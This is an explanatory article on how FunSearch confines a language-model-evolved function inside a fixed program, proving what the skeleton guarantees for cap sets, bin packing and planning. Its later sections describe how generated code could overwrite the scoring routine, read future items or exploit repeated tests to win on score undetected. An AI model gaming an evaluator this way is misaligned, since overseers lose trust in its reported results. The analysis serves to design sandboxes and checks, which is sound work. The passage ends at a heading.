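# Fixed program skeletons with one evolvable function: how far they limit what generated code can do

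## How one replaceable function sits inside a fixed program

FunSearch is a method for finding computer programs with the help of a large language model, a system trained on text and code that continues whatever text it receives. Google DeepMind and academic co-authors published it in 2023 and applied it to open problems in mathematics and computer science. People write almost all of the program in advance and leave a single function for the model to write, usually one that scores each available option. The model repeatedly generates new versions of that function, a computer runs each one, and the versions that do well become examples for the next round.

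The *skeleton* is the fixed, human-written program that calls the function and builds a solution from its results. The *evolved function* is the one function whose body the language model writes and rewrites. The *interface* consists of the arguments that the skeleton passes to the function and the value that the function must return. An *evaluator* runs each candidate program on test inputs and scores it. A *priority function* is an evolved function that returns a number used to decide how soon to choose an option.

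This arrangement leaves the model more room than it first appears to. The skeleton needs only numbers from the function, but the function is ordinary Python code, so it can loop, keep data from one call to the next and import libraries. How much the design limits the effects of generated code depends on where one looks for them, as the two best-known FunSearch problems show.

### The cap set problem

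The main problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, is a combinatorics problem of finding the largest cap set for each *n*. A cap set is a collection of vectors with *n* entries, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors add up to the zero vector. Addition works modulo 3, so 1 + 2 gives 0. Geometrically, no three points in the collection lie on a line, if lines can run off one edge of the grid and come back at the opposite edge.

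In two dimensions there are nine vectors, and the four vectors (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Three entries add up to 0 modulo 3 only if they are all equal or all different. Entries drawn from 0 and 1 cannot be all different, so three of these vectors can sum to zero only if they are all the same. No fifth vector can be added. For example, (0,2) completes a line with (0,0) and (0,1), and (2,2) completes one with (0,0) and (1,1). In every dimension n, the vectors made only of 0s and 1s form a cap set with 2<sup>n</sup> members, according to the editorial introduction to Tyrrell's *New lower bounds for cap sets* (2023).

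Much larger cap sets exist in higher dimensions, but they are hard to find. Eight dimensions have 6,561 vectors and about seven million lines to avoid. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimated the number of possibilities in eight dimensions at around 3<sup>1600</sup>. When they wrote, mathematicians knew the exact maximum size of a cap set only up to six dimensions.

The researchers gave FunSearch this problem as a short Python file with four functions. `main` is the entry point: it calls `solve` for a given dimension and hands the result to `evaluate`. `evaluate` checks the collection, returning its size if it is a cap set and an empty value if it is not. `solve` is the skeleton proper. In outline it does the following:

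```
for every vector v in dimension n:
    score[v] = priority(v, n)        <- the evolved function
put the vectors in order, highest score first
start with an empty collection
for every vector v in that order:
    if v completes no line with vectors already in, add it
return the collection
```

The fourth function, `priority`, is the only one the language model rewrites. It receives one vector and the dimension, and it returns one number. `solve` calls `priority` on every vector before adding any to the collection, so `priority` never receives the half-built collection. Suppose a version gives (0,0), (0,1) and (0,2) the three highest scores, in that order. The skeleton adds (0,0) and (0,1), rejects (0,2) because the three sum to zero modulo 3, and moves on to the vector with the next-highest score.

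The initial, human-written version of `priority` returns 0 for every vector, yet `solve` still builds a respectable set with it. If the file lists the vectors in counting order, the tie makes `solve` work from the last vector to the first and keep exactly those made of 1s and 2s. It rejects any vector containing a 0, because replacing the 0s with 1s gives one vector already in the set, replacing them with 2s gives another, and the three form a line. The resulting set has four vectors in two dimensions and 256 in eight, where a larger set would require a better order.

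### Online bin packing

The other problem, online bin packing, is a practical one. Items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and a packer must put each into a bin of fixed capacity before the next arrives, using as few bins as possible. *Online* means that the packer can't see later items in advance. Two simple rules have long been standard. First fit puts the item into the first bin that has room, and best fit puts it into the bin where it leaves the least space. If three bins have 6, 4 and 10 units free and an item of size 3 arrives, first fit chooses the bin with 6 units free and best fit chooses the bin with 4, leaving a gap of 1 that may never be filled.

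Here the construction loop sits partly in `main`:

```
for every arriving item:
    find the bins that have room for it
    scores = heuristic(item, free space in those bins)   <- the evolved function
    put the item into the bin with the highest score
```

The evolved function, called `heuristic` in this file, takes the size of the item and a list of the free space in each bin that can hold it, and returns a list with a score for each bin. A small `solve` function picks the bin with the highest score, and `main` subtracts the item's size from that bin's free space. `evaluate` then checks that the packing is valid and returns the negative of the number of bins used, so that using fewer bins gives a higher score. The search started from best fit, which scores each bin by the negative of the space the item would leave. For an item of size 3 and bins with 6, 4 and 10 units free, the scores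 are −3, −1 and −7, so `solve` picks the bin with 4.

The cap set function runs once for every vector before construction begins, while the bin-packing function runs once for every item during construction. Each call gives the bin-packing function new information about the results of its earlier scores. Both functions return only numbers, and in both files a high-scoring option must also pass a human-written check to be used in the solution.

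### The search loop

In each cycle of the search, FunSearch draws two earlier versions of the function from a store, favoring high scores and short code. It writes them into a prompt in order of score, adding *v0* and *v1* to their names. The prompt ends with the header of a new function marked *v2*, and the language model writes the body. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used Codey, a code-writing model based on Google's PaLM 2, without training it further on their problems.

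An evaluator then places the new function in the file and runs `main` on a set of inputs. For cap sets, these are one or more dimensions; for bin packing, they are a batch of sample problems. FunSearch combines the scores into one, for instance by taking their mean. It discards versions that exceed the time and memory limits or produce invalid output, and stores the others. To keep the stored versions from growing alike, it divides them into separate populations called islands. Periodically, it clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each from one of the best programs on a surviving island.

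The published results each took on the order of a million samples, typically with 15 copies of the model writing functions and 150 evaluators running them. In the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimated that two million samples would cost between $800 and $1,400 on rented machines. They thought the model made little use of the problem's context and described it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs with an occasional interesting idea. Nobody reads a million functions before they run, so selection depends almost entirely on the score. If a function finishes within the limits and its output passes the checks, nothing else it does while computing its number affects whether it survives.

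### Results from 2023 to 2026

In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors, while the previous best had 496. In dimensions three to seven, it matched the best known sizes. According to the supplement, only 4 of 140 runs reached 512.

Bin packing results are measured against a lower bound on the number of bins that even a packer who knew every item in advance would need. On the Weibull 100k test set, which has 100,000 items with sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution (one that fits many real scheduling loads), best fit used 3.79% more bins than the bound, and the evolved function used 0.03% more. The improvement was much smaller elsewhere. On the smallest instances of the OR-Library, a standard collection of test problems, the excess fell from 5.81% to 5.30%. All of these items were simulated.

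FunSearch also raised the lower bound on the *capacity* of cap sets, which describes how fast they can grow with dimension. The capacity is the smallest number that the *n*th root of *c* never exceeds in any dimension *n*, where *c* is the size of the largest cap set in that dimension. Joining the vectors of two cap sets end to end in every combination gives a cap set in the combined dimension, so any single cap set yields a lower bound on the capacity. The 512-vector set gives a bound of only 2.181, while a much older set of 112 vectors in six dimensions gives 2.196. The better bounds come from *admissible sets*, which specify how to combine small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch built these with the same type of greedy skeleton and a new priority function, raising the bound from Tyrrell's 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed a symmetry in one of the evolved functions and restricted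 the search to symmetric sets, which raised the bound to 2.2202.

The record has moved several times since.

| Lower bound on the capacity | Source | How the result came about |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2173 | Edel, 2004 | mathematical product construction |
| 2.2180 | Tyrrell | admissible set from a general-purpose constraint solver |
| 2.2202 | Romera-Paredes and colleagues | evolved priority function |
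| 2.2203 | Zhai and colleagues, August 2025 | evolved priority function with adjustable parts |
| 2.22175 | Naslund, September 2026 | announced construction |
| 2.2292 | Lu, November 2026 | explicit construction with a computer-checked certificate |

*X-evolve* (Zhai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) kept the FunSearch specification, with its `evaluate`, `solve` and `priority` functions, but asked the model to mark parts of its code as adjustable. A separate search then tried combinations of those parts, so one call to the model covered many versions of the function. The resulting lower bound of 2.2203 on the cap set capacity was still the record in June 2026. That month, *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (Hametner and Tyrrell, 2026) proved that repeated products of a single cap set can never give the true capacity, because a set with a better growth rate always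 exists in some higher dimension. The proof needs no program search, and by the paper's calculation it improves 2.2203 only in the 452nd decimal place.

A much larger improvement came in the autumn, when Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, cited the bound of 2.22175 that Naslund had announced in September and proved one above 2.2292. The gain over X-evolve is almost 0.009, about three times the total gain from Edel to X-evolve. The work is a preprint by an independent researcher, and the proof depends on a long finite computation, so it deserves some caution until others have rerun the certificate. Lu designed the construction by hand but used one ingredient produced by an evolved function. Its seven-dimensional part is built from what remains of FunSearch's 512-vector cap set after one coordinate is deleted.

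The design remained in use after losing this record. In *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions*, Vicenzi, Christofferson and colleagues (November 2026) applied it to the problem of dividing the whole numbers from 1 to *N* into a fixed number of classes so that no class contains two different numbers together with their sum. The aim is to make *N* as large as possible. A fixed solver takes the numbers in order. The evolved function scores each class for the next number, and the solver tries the classes from the highest score down, using the first one that passes a separate validity check. This interface is wider than the one for cap sets because the function also receives the whole partition built so far. With five classes, the method reached 195. A constraint solver, which can revise earlier choices, reached 207 with the help of structural hints from another mathematician's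 solution. Vicenzi and colleagues attribute the gap to their greedy solver, which never revises a placement, and to the particular rule they evolved, not to FunSearch in general.

### Why the researchers fixed the rest of the program

FunSearch uses a skeleton to get better results. In principle the method needs only an evaluator and some initial program, so Romera-Paredes and colleagues could have let the model write all of `solve`. They found that performance tended to improve significantly when the model wrote only part of it. The model can then use all its samples on the part that is hard to invent, instead of rewriting familiar code, where any mistake would ruin the entire program. The researchers acknowledged that a fixed skeleton may rule out some programs, but judged the better results worth that limitation. They also wrote in the supplement that the skeleton raises the chances of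 success, and an experiment without it did worse.

*FunSearch* (Fawzi, 2026), a set of lecture slides by one of the co-authors, adds another reason, which is that the greedy algorithm is guaranteed to give a cap set. This comes closer to a safety property, but it covers only the final mathematical object, not what the computer does while producing it. None of these explanations presents the skeleton as a way to contain generated code. Whether it does so as a by-product has to be determined from how the programs work.

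### Two outputs and three questions

In FunSearch, the language model outputs source code, and that code returns a number or a list of numbers when it runs. Vicenzi and colleagues state that the model receives examples, a task description and the interface, and produces a new priority function in Python. Only the values this function returns have to fit the interface. Much of the confusion about this design comes from mixing up the model's output with the code's output. A statement such as "the model only outputs a score" is wrong for FunSearch, but would be right for a system in which the model itself read each vector and answered with a number.

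The evolvable function can have side effects that don't change its score. For example, the starting version of the cap set function returns 0 for every vector. If a line added before the return appends a word to a file on disk, the function still returns the same values, so `solve` puts the vectors in the same order and builds the same cap set, and `evaluate` reports the same size. In eight dimensions, however, the function also writes to the disk 6,561 times. Nothing in the skeleton records or prevents this. Preventing it requires something outside the skeleton, such as a *sandbox*, an environment that limits the time, memory, files and network available to a running program.

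The question of how much the design limits generated code has three parts. The first is what the returned value can do. In the cap set program, it can change the order of 6,561 vectors, and in the bin-packing program, it can pick one of the bins with room. Readers can work this out from the skeleton alone if the function only returns a value.

What the generated code can do while it runs depends on the programming language, the process's operating system permissions, and any sandbox around it. Reading the skeleton does not show this. A function can have an effect without returning a value, for example by running forever or using up the memory.

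The remaining risk comes from acting on the value the function returns. A cap set is a list of vectors, and a bad one wastes some computing time. Bin packing is closer to everyday operations, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues name scheduling jobs on computing clusters as one use for it. When the items are jobs and the bins are machines, the scores determine where each job runs. An evolved function could access no files, finish in a millisecond and return ordinary numbers, yet still send every urgent job to the most crowded machine with room for it, and the check for free space would allow each placement.

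## What the fixed program guarantees if the function only returns a number

The proofs below assume that the evolved function only returns a value. This means it is *pure* (its result depends only on its arguments, and it changes nothing outside itself) and *total* (it finishes and returns a value for every permitted input). The starting function for cap sets, which returns 0 for every vector, is both. Python enforces neither property, so something else has to ensure them for real code. The proofs are new derivations from the printed code, not results quoted from a paper.

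### Any finite scores give a complete cap set

Whatever finite numbers the cap set function returns, the skeleton builds a *complete* cap set, one that no other vector can be added to. *Complete 3-term arithmetic progression free sets of small size in vector spaces* (2024) notes that this is equivalent to every vector outside the set lying on a line through two vectors inside it.

The skeleton tries every vector and rejects one exactly when two members of the set already lie on a line with it. The result is a cap set because, if it contained three different vectors on a line, the skeleton would have rejected the last of the three to be added. The result is also complete. Any vector left outside was rejected because of two members on a line with it, and the skeleton never removes members, so those two still block it at the end.

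The scores determine the order in which the skeleton tries the vectors, and both halves of the proof hold for any order. A result is *valid by construction* when the way the skeleton builds it guarantees that it meets the rules, whatever scores the skeleton receives. The philosophers Dean and Naibo (2024) similarly observe in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* that the template and any priority program together determine exactly one cap set, although an arbitrary program is unlikely to give a large one.

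Whether the function's scores are finite matters in only one of the two programs that Romera-Paredes and colleagues printed. The fuller program, in their supplement, changes a vector's score to minus infinity once the vector is in the set or blocked, and stops when every score is minus infinity. If the function returns minus infinity for a vector, the program never tries that vector. The result is still a cap set, but it may be possible to add more vectors to it, and a function that returned minus infinity for every vector would produce an empty set. The shorter program still tries a vector with a score of minus infinity, but tries it last because that is the lowest possible score.

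The proof also applies to FunSearch's record cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions. A skeleton of this kind produced it, so the set is complete, and a cap set of 513 vectors in the same dimension would have to leave out at least one of those 512.

### Every complete cap set is within reach

The cap set skeleton guarantees a valid result, yet with the right function it can still return any complete cap set. A skeleton that always returned the same harmless result would also guarantee validity, but it would make the evolved function pointless. Suppose *M* is a complete cap set, and the function returns 1.0 for each member of *M* and 0.0 for every other vector. The skeleton tries the members of *M* first and adds them all, because no three of them lie on a line. Every remaining vector lies on a line through two members, so the skeleton rejects the rest and returns *M*.

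A largest cap set is always complete, since otherwise adding a vector would give a larger one. The skeleton can therefore produce the largest cap sets in every dimension, including ones nobody has found. It excludes only invalid collections and cap sets with room for another vector, and every such cap set is smaller than some complete one.

In the 2023 article, Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that they "search the full space" through the skeleton, and also that a fixed skeleton may constrain the programs that the search can discover. Both statements are right, because the skeleton rules out many programs but does not rule out any complete cap set.

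Romera-Paredes and colleagues called it perhaps surprising that their priority functions produce good cap sets without information about which vectors are already in the set. Letting the functions use that information did not improve the results. The proof shows that the information could not, in principle, have put any additional complete cap set within reach. It could only have made good functions easier to write, and it did not do so in their attempts.

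The same reasoning applies to the weak Schur problem, where Vicenzi and colleagues attribute the gap between 195 and 207 partly to their greedy solver. Suppose a function gives each number's class in the 207 partition a score of 1 and every other class 0. The greedy solver would then place each number where that partition has it, and every placement would pass the validity check. The skeleton can therefore produce the better partition without revising earlier placements. The difficulty is finding a function that makes the right early choices before anything shows that they are right.

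In the cap set problem too, a function that produces a given result can exist without the search being likely to find it. The function for *M* has to describe *M*. If *M* follows no pattern, the function has to list all 512 vectors, with eight entries each, and FunSearch favors short programs. Zhai and colleagues put the number of ways to choose 512 vectors in eight dimensions at about 10<sup>779</sup>. The search can realistically find only the tiny fraction of sets that a short rule can describe.

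### What a function that returns 0 produces

The starting function gives every vector the same score, so the skeleton's rule for ties determines the result. The fuller program takes tied vectors in lexicographic order (dictionary order, with digits in place of letters).

| Step | Vector added | Vectors newly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,0) | none |
| 2 | (0,1) | (0,2) |
| 3 | (1,0) | (2,0) and (2,2) |
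| 4 | (1,1) | (1,2) and (2,1) |

Four vectors are in and the other five are blocked, so the program stops.

The shorter program goes through tied vectors from the other end of the list and keeps those made of 1s and 2s. The same argument, with the digits 0 and 2 exchanged, shows that in every dimension the fuller program keeps exactly the vectors made of 0s and 1s.

Either way, the result has 2<sup>n</sup> vectors. An outside student project, *Extending Applications of FunSearch*, lists the initial greedy result in dimension 11 as 2,048 vectors, which matches 2<sup>11</sup>. In eight dimensions, the constant function produces 256 vectors, half of the evolved function's 512.

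A function can also do worse than one that returns 0, but only down to a limit. Grace and Voloch (2026) prove in *Algebraic Capsets* that a complete cap set with *N* members must satisfy *N*(*N* + 1)/2 ≥ 3<sup>n</sup>. This is because the members form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, each pair blocks one vector, and the members and blocked vectors together must account for all 3<sup>n</sup> vectors. In two dimensions the set must have at least four members, which is also the maximum, so every function with finite scores does equally well. In eight dimensions it must have at least 115, since 114 members would account for at most 6,555 of the 6,561 vectors.

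This floor guarantees only modest quality. It grows roughly like 1.73<sup>n</sup>, while the constant function gives a cap set of size 2<sup>n</sup>, so the gap widens as the dimension grows. Grace and Voloch also construct complete cap sets whose size is proportional to their bound. For each of those sets, some priority function makes the skeleton build it, so in high dimensions a badly chosen function can do far worse than a constant one.

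### How much information passes through the interface

In eight dimensions, a pure function can affect the result only through the 6,561 scores it returns. Stored in the usual 64-bit format, they take up about 52 kilobytes. The skeleton uses less information than that because only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score or adding 10 to each doesn't change the result.

There are about 10<sup>22,196</sup> ways to order 6,561 vectors, but huge numbers of them produce the same set. If the members of *M* come first, for example, the result is *M* whatever order they are in. The finished set either includes or excludes each vector, so recording it takes at most 6,561 bits, or about 820 bytes. The evaluator then reduces the set to its size, a single whole number.

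Scores can't make the skeleton run for long either. The shorter program tries each vector once, so in eight dimensions it makes 6,561 attempts whatever the function returns. Only the evaluator's time limit restricts how long the function itself runs. A total function must finish, but if it took a second for each vector, scoring alone would take nearly two hours.

### Bin packing

The bin-packing program also guarantees valid results. It gives the function only bins with room for the item, rather than checking the function's choice afterward. Each item therefore goes into exactly one bin, and no bin exceeds its capacity. This requires that some bin always has room. Providing as many bins as items ensures this, as long as no item is larger than a bin.

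Malformed output doesn't break the guarantee. If the function returns too many scores and the highest one has no corresponding bin, the program stops with an error instead of putting the item into a bin without room for it.

For one fixed sequence of items, a pure function can reproduce any valid packing, including the best one possible with full knowledge of the future. The function receives only the item's size and the free space in each bin that has room for it, so it could fail only if two calls had identical inputs but needed different answers. No two calls have identical inputs, because placing an item reduces the total free space in bins with room for that size, and that total never grows back. A lookup table can therefore supply the right bin each time. The table would be useless for a different sequence, and how well evolved rules work on new items has to be tested.

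The fixed program guarantees a minimum result for cap sets but not for bin packing. If the function scores each bin by its free space, the program always picks the emptiest bin. With 100 items of size 1 and 100 bins of capacity 100, it puts each item in its own bin, although all of them would fit in one. Every placement is valid, and the program's final check passes.

A good average score does not rule out behavior like this on unusual inputs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that online packing rules designed for strong worst-case performance often do poorly in practice. FunSearch selects rules by their results on sample problems. Any tighter worst-case bound for an evolved rule has to be proved from the rule's code, because the skeleton guarantees only a bound of one bin per item.

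### Heuristics in planning

The same division of work occurs in *classical planning*, the problem of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to a goal when the effect of every action is known. Most planners use a *heuristic function*, which estimates how far a state is from the goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had language models write these functions in Python and inserted them into an existing planner, Pyperplan. They requested 25 functions for each type of problem, ran them all on training tasks and kept the one that solved the most, without evolving any of them.

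The fixed part of the program is greedy best-first search. It keeps a list of states it has reached but not yet explored. At each step it takes the state with the lowest estimate, applies every action the rules allow there, and adds the new states to the list. When it reaches a state that satisfies the goal, it returns the actions that led there.

Suppose a truck and a box are in city 1 and the box has to go to city 2. The planner can load the box or drive the truck away empty. A poor heuristic gives the empty drive the lower estimate, so the planner explores that first and finds that the truck can only drive back. It then takes the other state from its list, in which the box is loaded, and finds the plan to load, drive and unload. The poor estimate added one step to the search, but the plan doesn't include the empty drive.

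Any plan the planner finds is valid, whatever estimates the function returns, because every state on the list comes from the starting state through permitted actions and the planner's own goal test decides when to stop. Corrêa and colleagues make this point and say that the heuristic influences only how efficiently the planner finds plans. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) relies on the same property for a system written in Rust, which uses model-written heuristics inside a search algorithm that remains provably correct.

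Infinite values are an exception here too, because an infinite estimate marks a state as a dead end, and a planner that drops such states may miss the only route to the goal. Corrêa and colleagues' instructions to the models included a reminder to return finite values for every state from which the goal is reachable.

In planning, unlike in the cap set program, the returned values strongly affect how long the fixed code runs, so a search can fail by running out of time. Corrêa and colleagues gave the planner 30 minutes for each of 720 test tasks. It solved 120 without guidance and 243 with a standard hand-designed heuristic called FF. With functions written by DeepSeek R1 it solved 373, but with functions from a much smaller model derived from R1 it solved only 214. Even with the R1 functions, it solved only 4 of the 90 tasks in one domain, compared with 10 using FF.

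Many of the generated functions failed to return a value. Each model wrote 200 functions, and 8.5% of R1's and 64.5% of the smaller model's crashed on every training task. These crashes are easy to notice, and the selection step discards the functions that cause them.

The fixed program also doesn't guarantee short plans. In Miconic, a domain about elevators carrying passengers, the R1 heuristic led to several plans of up to 1,500 steps, while FF never produced one longer than 800. R1 still solved more Miconic tasks than FF, 90 against 74, and in another domain its plans were consistently shorter. The experiment counted any valid plan as a success, so it didn't select for short ones.

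Some search algorithms guarantee a lowest-cost plan, but only if the heuristic has a property that the skeleton cannot supply. A* search adds the cost of reaching a state to the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost and explores the state with the lowest total first. It returns a lowest-cost plan if the heuristic never overestimates. Suppose one action leads straight to the goal at a cost of 3, while a detour through state A takes two actions costing 1 each. If the heuristic estimates the remaining cost from A at 5 instead of 1, A* gives the detour a total of 6 and returns the direct plan, which is valid but costs 3 instead of 2. Corrêa and colleagues told the models that overestimating was acceptable for greedy search, and both of the selected functions they discuss in detail can overestimate. Using these functions in A* would remove the guarantee of a lowest-cost plan without causing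 an error.

Which function the model writes matters more than how much code it writes. Corrêa and colleagues contrast their method with earlier work by Katz and colleagues, in which the model wrote the function that lists the states one action away and the function that tests for the goal. An error in the function that lists states can put an impossible move into a plan, and an error in the goal test can stop the search at a state that doesn't meet the goal. If both functions are correct, every plan that method finds is valid, but it needs human feedback when they aren't.

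### Checking the result or trusting its construction

The two printed cap set programs differ in how they score the finished set:

```
shorter program:   if the set is a cap set, return its size
                   otherwise return nothing
fuller program:    return its size
```

If the function is pure, the difference has no effect, because the check in the shorter program never fails. It matters only if the skeleton contains a bug or the function has changed something outside itself. If `solve` somehow returned all 6,561 vectors, the shorter program would return nothing and FunSearch would discard the function. The fuller program would report a cap set of size 6,561, and the function would become the highest-scoring one in the store.

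The fuller program therefore relies entirely on the skeleton running as written. The same is true of four more specifications in the supplement by Romera-Paredes and colleagues, two for admissible sets and two for other combinatorial problems. In each of them, `evaluate` returns the length of whatever `solve` has built. The shorter program does include a check, but it isn't independent because it runs in the same program as the generated function.

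A separate check on the saved result avoids this dependence, and for cap sets it takes little computation. For each of the 130,816 pairs in a set of 512 vectors, a short program computes the one vector that would complete the line and looks for it in the set. The check doesn't require trust in the function, the skeleton or the language model. Fawzi describes FunSearch as combining trusted, fast verification with a model that "we do not trust". Dean and Naibo explain that such a check is possible because results of this type are claims that some finite object exists, and a finite calculation on the object settles them.

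Vicenzi and colleagues used both kinds of assurance. Their evaluator only counts the numbers placed, and they argue that the partition is valid if the priority function is "read-only". This condition matters because their skeleton passes the partition itself to the function, which could then change it. They also checked separately that the finished partition contains each number from 1 to 195 exactly once, and tested all 9,409 pairs whose sum is at most 195.

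When the function returns the object itself instead of scores, only a check can ensure that the result is valid. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026) describes a FunSearch application in which the evolved function outputs a pair of permutations (rearrangements of a list). The function is still called `priority` for historical reasons, but it doesn't rank anything. Its output goes to the evaluator without passing through a greedy loop, and the paper raises the question of how to keep that output in the required form.

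Checking a finished object can't show that a heuristic never overestimates or that a function always finishes, since those are claims about every possible input. The check may also come too late. The bin-packing program checks the whole packing after the last item has arrived, which is fine in a simulation. But if the items are jobs starting on real machines, each placement takes effect at once, so the protection has to come from the step that offers only machines with room.

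## What loops, stored state and imports let the function do

The guarantees for cap sets and bin packing assume that the function only returns a value. Evolved functions are Python code, so they can also loop, store data, import libraries and change objects that belong to other code. Some of these features leave the guarantees intact, but others remove them.

### Loops and recursion

A function with an endless loop never returns, so it isn't total. LLM4AD's *Online demo*, a tutorial for a software package that runs searches like FunSearch, includes a packing function that has the usual name, arguments and return type, but whose body is only an endless loop. The evaluator stops it after ten seconds and records no score.

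A recursive function, which calls itself, can also take impractically long to run. Python stops a chain of calls that grows too deep, but a function that calls itself twice at each level makes over a billion calls to reach a depth of only 30. FunSearch allows recursion, and when it renames a function for a prompt, it also renames the function's calls to itself.

Loops can use up memory as well as time. FunSearch also searched for the largest set of points in a graph with no two of them connected, and one of its functions raised the best known size for one graph from 748 to 754. This function builds a list of every sequence of *n* numbers between 1 and *n* − 1 each time the skeleton calls it. The record came from *n* = 4, where the list has 81 entries. For *n* = 7, the list would have 279,936 entries, and the skeleton would call the function about 19 million times.

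A loop can contain a complete search procedure. A function that returns 1 for the members of a complete cap set *M* and 0 for everything else makes the cap set skeleton return *M*. Instead of storing a list of the members, the function could search for a large cap set each time the skeleton calls it, then return 1 if the input vector is in the set it found. If that search always finishes and always finds the same set, the function is still pure and total, so the result is still a complete cap set. But the function has done the construction, and the skeleton merely rebuilds the set. The phrase "the model writes only a scoring rule" therefore describes the generated code's place in the program and doesn't indicate how much of the work that code does.

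### State kept between calls

A Python function can store data in a variable that outlasts the call. The function that searches for *M* could therefore run its search on the first call and reuse the result in the other 6,560. If the program has 30 seconds in eight dimensions, a function that repeats its search has less than 5 milliseconds per call, while one that stores the result can use most of the 30 seconds for a single search. Storing the result only saves time here and doesn't change any vector's score.

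Other uses of state change the scores. Suppose a function ignores the vector it receives and returns the number of calls made so far. In two dimensions, the fuller cap set program calls it for (0,0) first and (2,2) last, so (0,0) scores 1 and (2,2) scores 9. The program then works backward from (2,2) and keeps the four vectors made of 1s and 2s. If the program called the same function on the same nine vectors in the opposite order, (0,0) would score 9 and the program would keep the four vectors made of 0s and 1s.

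Both results are complete cap sets. Stored state alone can't change that, because the proof holds for any finite scores, however the function computes them. The bin-packing guarantee still holds for the same reason.

However, stored state can make results harder to reproduce. Dean and Naibo observe that the template and the priority program together determine exactly one cap set, but this holds only if the scores don't depend on earlier calls. A function that stores data or draws random numbers could produce a record set in one run and a smaller set in the next. Mathematicians could still check the saved set, but they couldn't rely on the saved code to reproduce it.

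### Imports

The skeleton's file imports libraries at the top, so an evolved function in the same file can use them without importing anything itself. The function behind the 754-point set uses NumPy, a library for calculations on lists and tables of numbers, and itertools, which generates combinations.

The GitHub user kitft maintains a modified copy of the code that the FunSearch researchers released, and warns users to be careful about these imports. By default, this version lets evolved functions import only itertools, NumPy, math, functools, collections and random. It also bans some functions by name, including Python's standard function for opening files and ten NumPy functions, most of which read or write files.

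The NumPy bans show that a library can do more than its main purpose suggests, since NumPy is used for arithmetic but can also save data to disk. Even the permitted libraries can make a function impure, because random supplies random numbers and functools includes a cache that stores results between calls. With a suitable library, the function can do whatever the running process has permission to do, which may include deleting files or opening network connections.

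### Sharing an interpreter with the skeleton

The evaluator puts the evolved function into the skeleton's file and runs both in one Python interpreter. Python does not protect one function's data from other functions in the same running program, so the evolved function can in principle read and change the skeleton's variables and replace its routines, including the one that calculates the score.

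A function that alters the skeleton's steps or data undermines the proofs in a way that loops and stored state do not. The cap set proof depends on the skeleton rejecting every vector that would complete a line. If the function has changed that step or the data it uses, the printed skeleton no longer describes what the computer is running.

Whether a function can accidentally change the skeleton's data depends largely on how the skeleton passes that data. The cap set skeleton passes each vector as a tuple, a type of list that Python code cannot modify. *QUBE* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which describes a variant of FunSearch, includes a bin-packing skeleton that passes a copy of the free-space list, so a function that overwrites the copy leaves the real bins unchanged. Its skeleton for the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, passes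 the best route found so far without copying it. If a function sorted the cities in that route to simplify its own calculation, it could replace a good route with a poor one. Passing copies prevents such accidents, but it doesn't stop the function from reaching the rest of the skeleton.

Stronger protection requires separate processes or machines. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, can run code in an isolated environment outside the main process. The institute's *Sandboxing* recommends considering this for tools that execute arbitrary Python code.

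### What a packing rule can know

Access to the skeleton's data matters especially in online bin packing, because the problem is difficult only if the packer doesn't know what comes next. Suppose each bin has capacity 10 and the first item has size 4. A second item of size 4 can go in the same bin or a new one, and the better choice depends on which items follow.

| Full sequence | Second 4 joins the first | Second 4 opens a new bin |
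|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 1 bin | 2 bins |
| 4, 4, 6, 6 | 3 bins | 2 bins |

Best fit puts the two 4s together, leaving a gap of 2. In the longer sequence, each 6 then needs its own bin, which makes three bins, although two would be enough with a 4 and a 6 in each. A column from the American Mathematical Society describes the same difficulty when a very large item comes at the end of a list. It suggests packing large items first, but an online packer cannot reorder the items.

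A *memoryless* rule uses only the current item and the free space in the bins. When the second 4 arrives, this information is the same in both sequences, so the rule must make the same choice in both and will use one bin too many in one of them. *Policy Matrix Evolution for Generation of Heuristics* (Özcan and Parkes, 2011) represents packing rules as matrices of scores, which can only supply numbers. If the rows stand for item sizes and the columns for free space, the choice here depends on whether the entry for size 4 and space 6 is larger than the entry for size 4 and space 10.

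FunSearch's printed packing rules are also memoryless, but they receive the whole list of bins at once and can compare them. The rule for Weibull-distributed items subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) found this step so opaque that they needed experiments to work out how the rule behaves.

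A rule *with memory* also stores information about earlier items. This doesn't help with the second 4, because in both sequences the only earlier item is the first 4. Memory can help over a longer sequence. The free space in a bin doesn't show whether the bin holds one item of size 4 or two smaller items, but a rule that records every size can learn that large items are common and leave room for them. Such a rule is still solving the online problem, because an online packer may remember earlier items.

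A *look-ahead* rule reads the items still to come. It can pack both sequences optimally, but it isn't solving the online problem. Such a rule is possible because the test program usually loads the whole sequence before packing the first item, and the evolved function runs in the same interpreter.

All three kinds of rule have the same type signature, taking an item size and an array of free space and returning an array of scores. The signature does not list any other data that the function reads. The evaluator can't distinguish the rules by score either, since a look-ahead rule appears to be a very good one.

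If the tests repeat, a rule can also use memory to anticipate later items. Suppose the evaluator always runs 4, 4 first and 4, 4, 6, 6 second, in the same process. A rule that counts the sequences it has started could put the 4s together the first time and separate them the second time. Starting a new process for each sequence removes the count, and testing on new sequences shows whether a rule depends on particular ones. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used separate sequences for training, selection and final testing. But new sequences don't expose a rule that looks ahead if the test program also loads them in full. Exposing such a rule requires a program that keeps later items out of the function's reach until they arrive.

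### The number of bins as a clue

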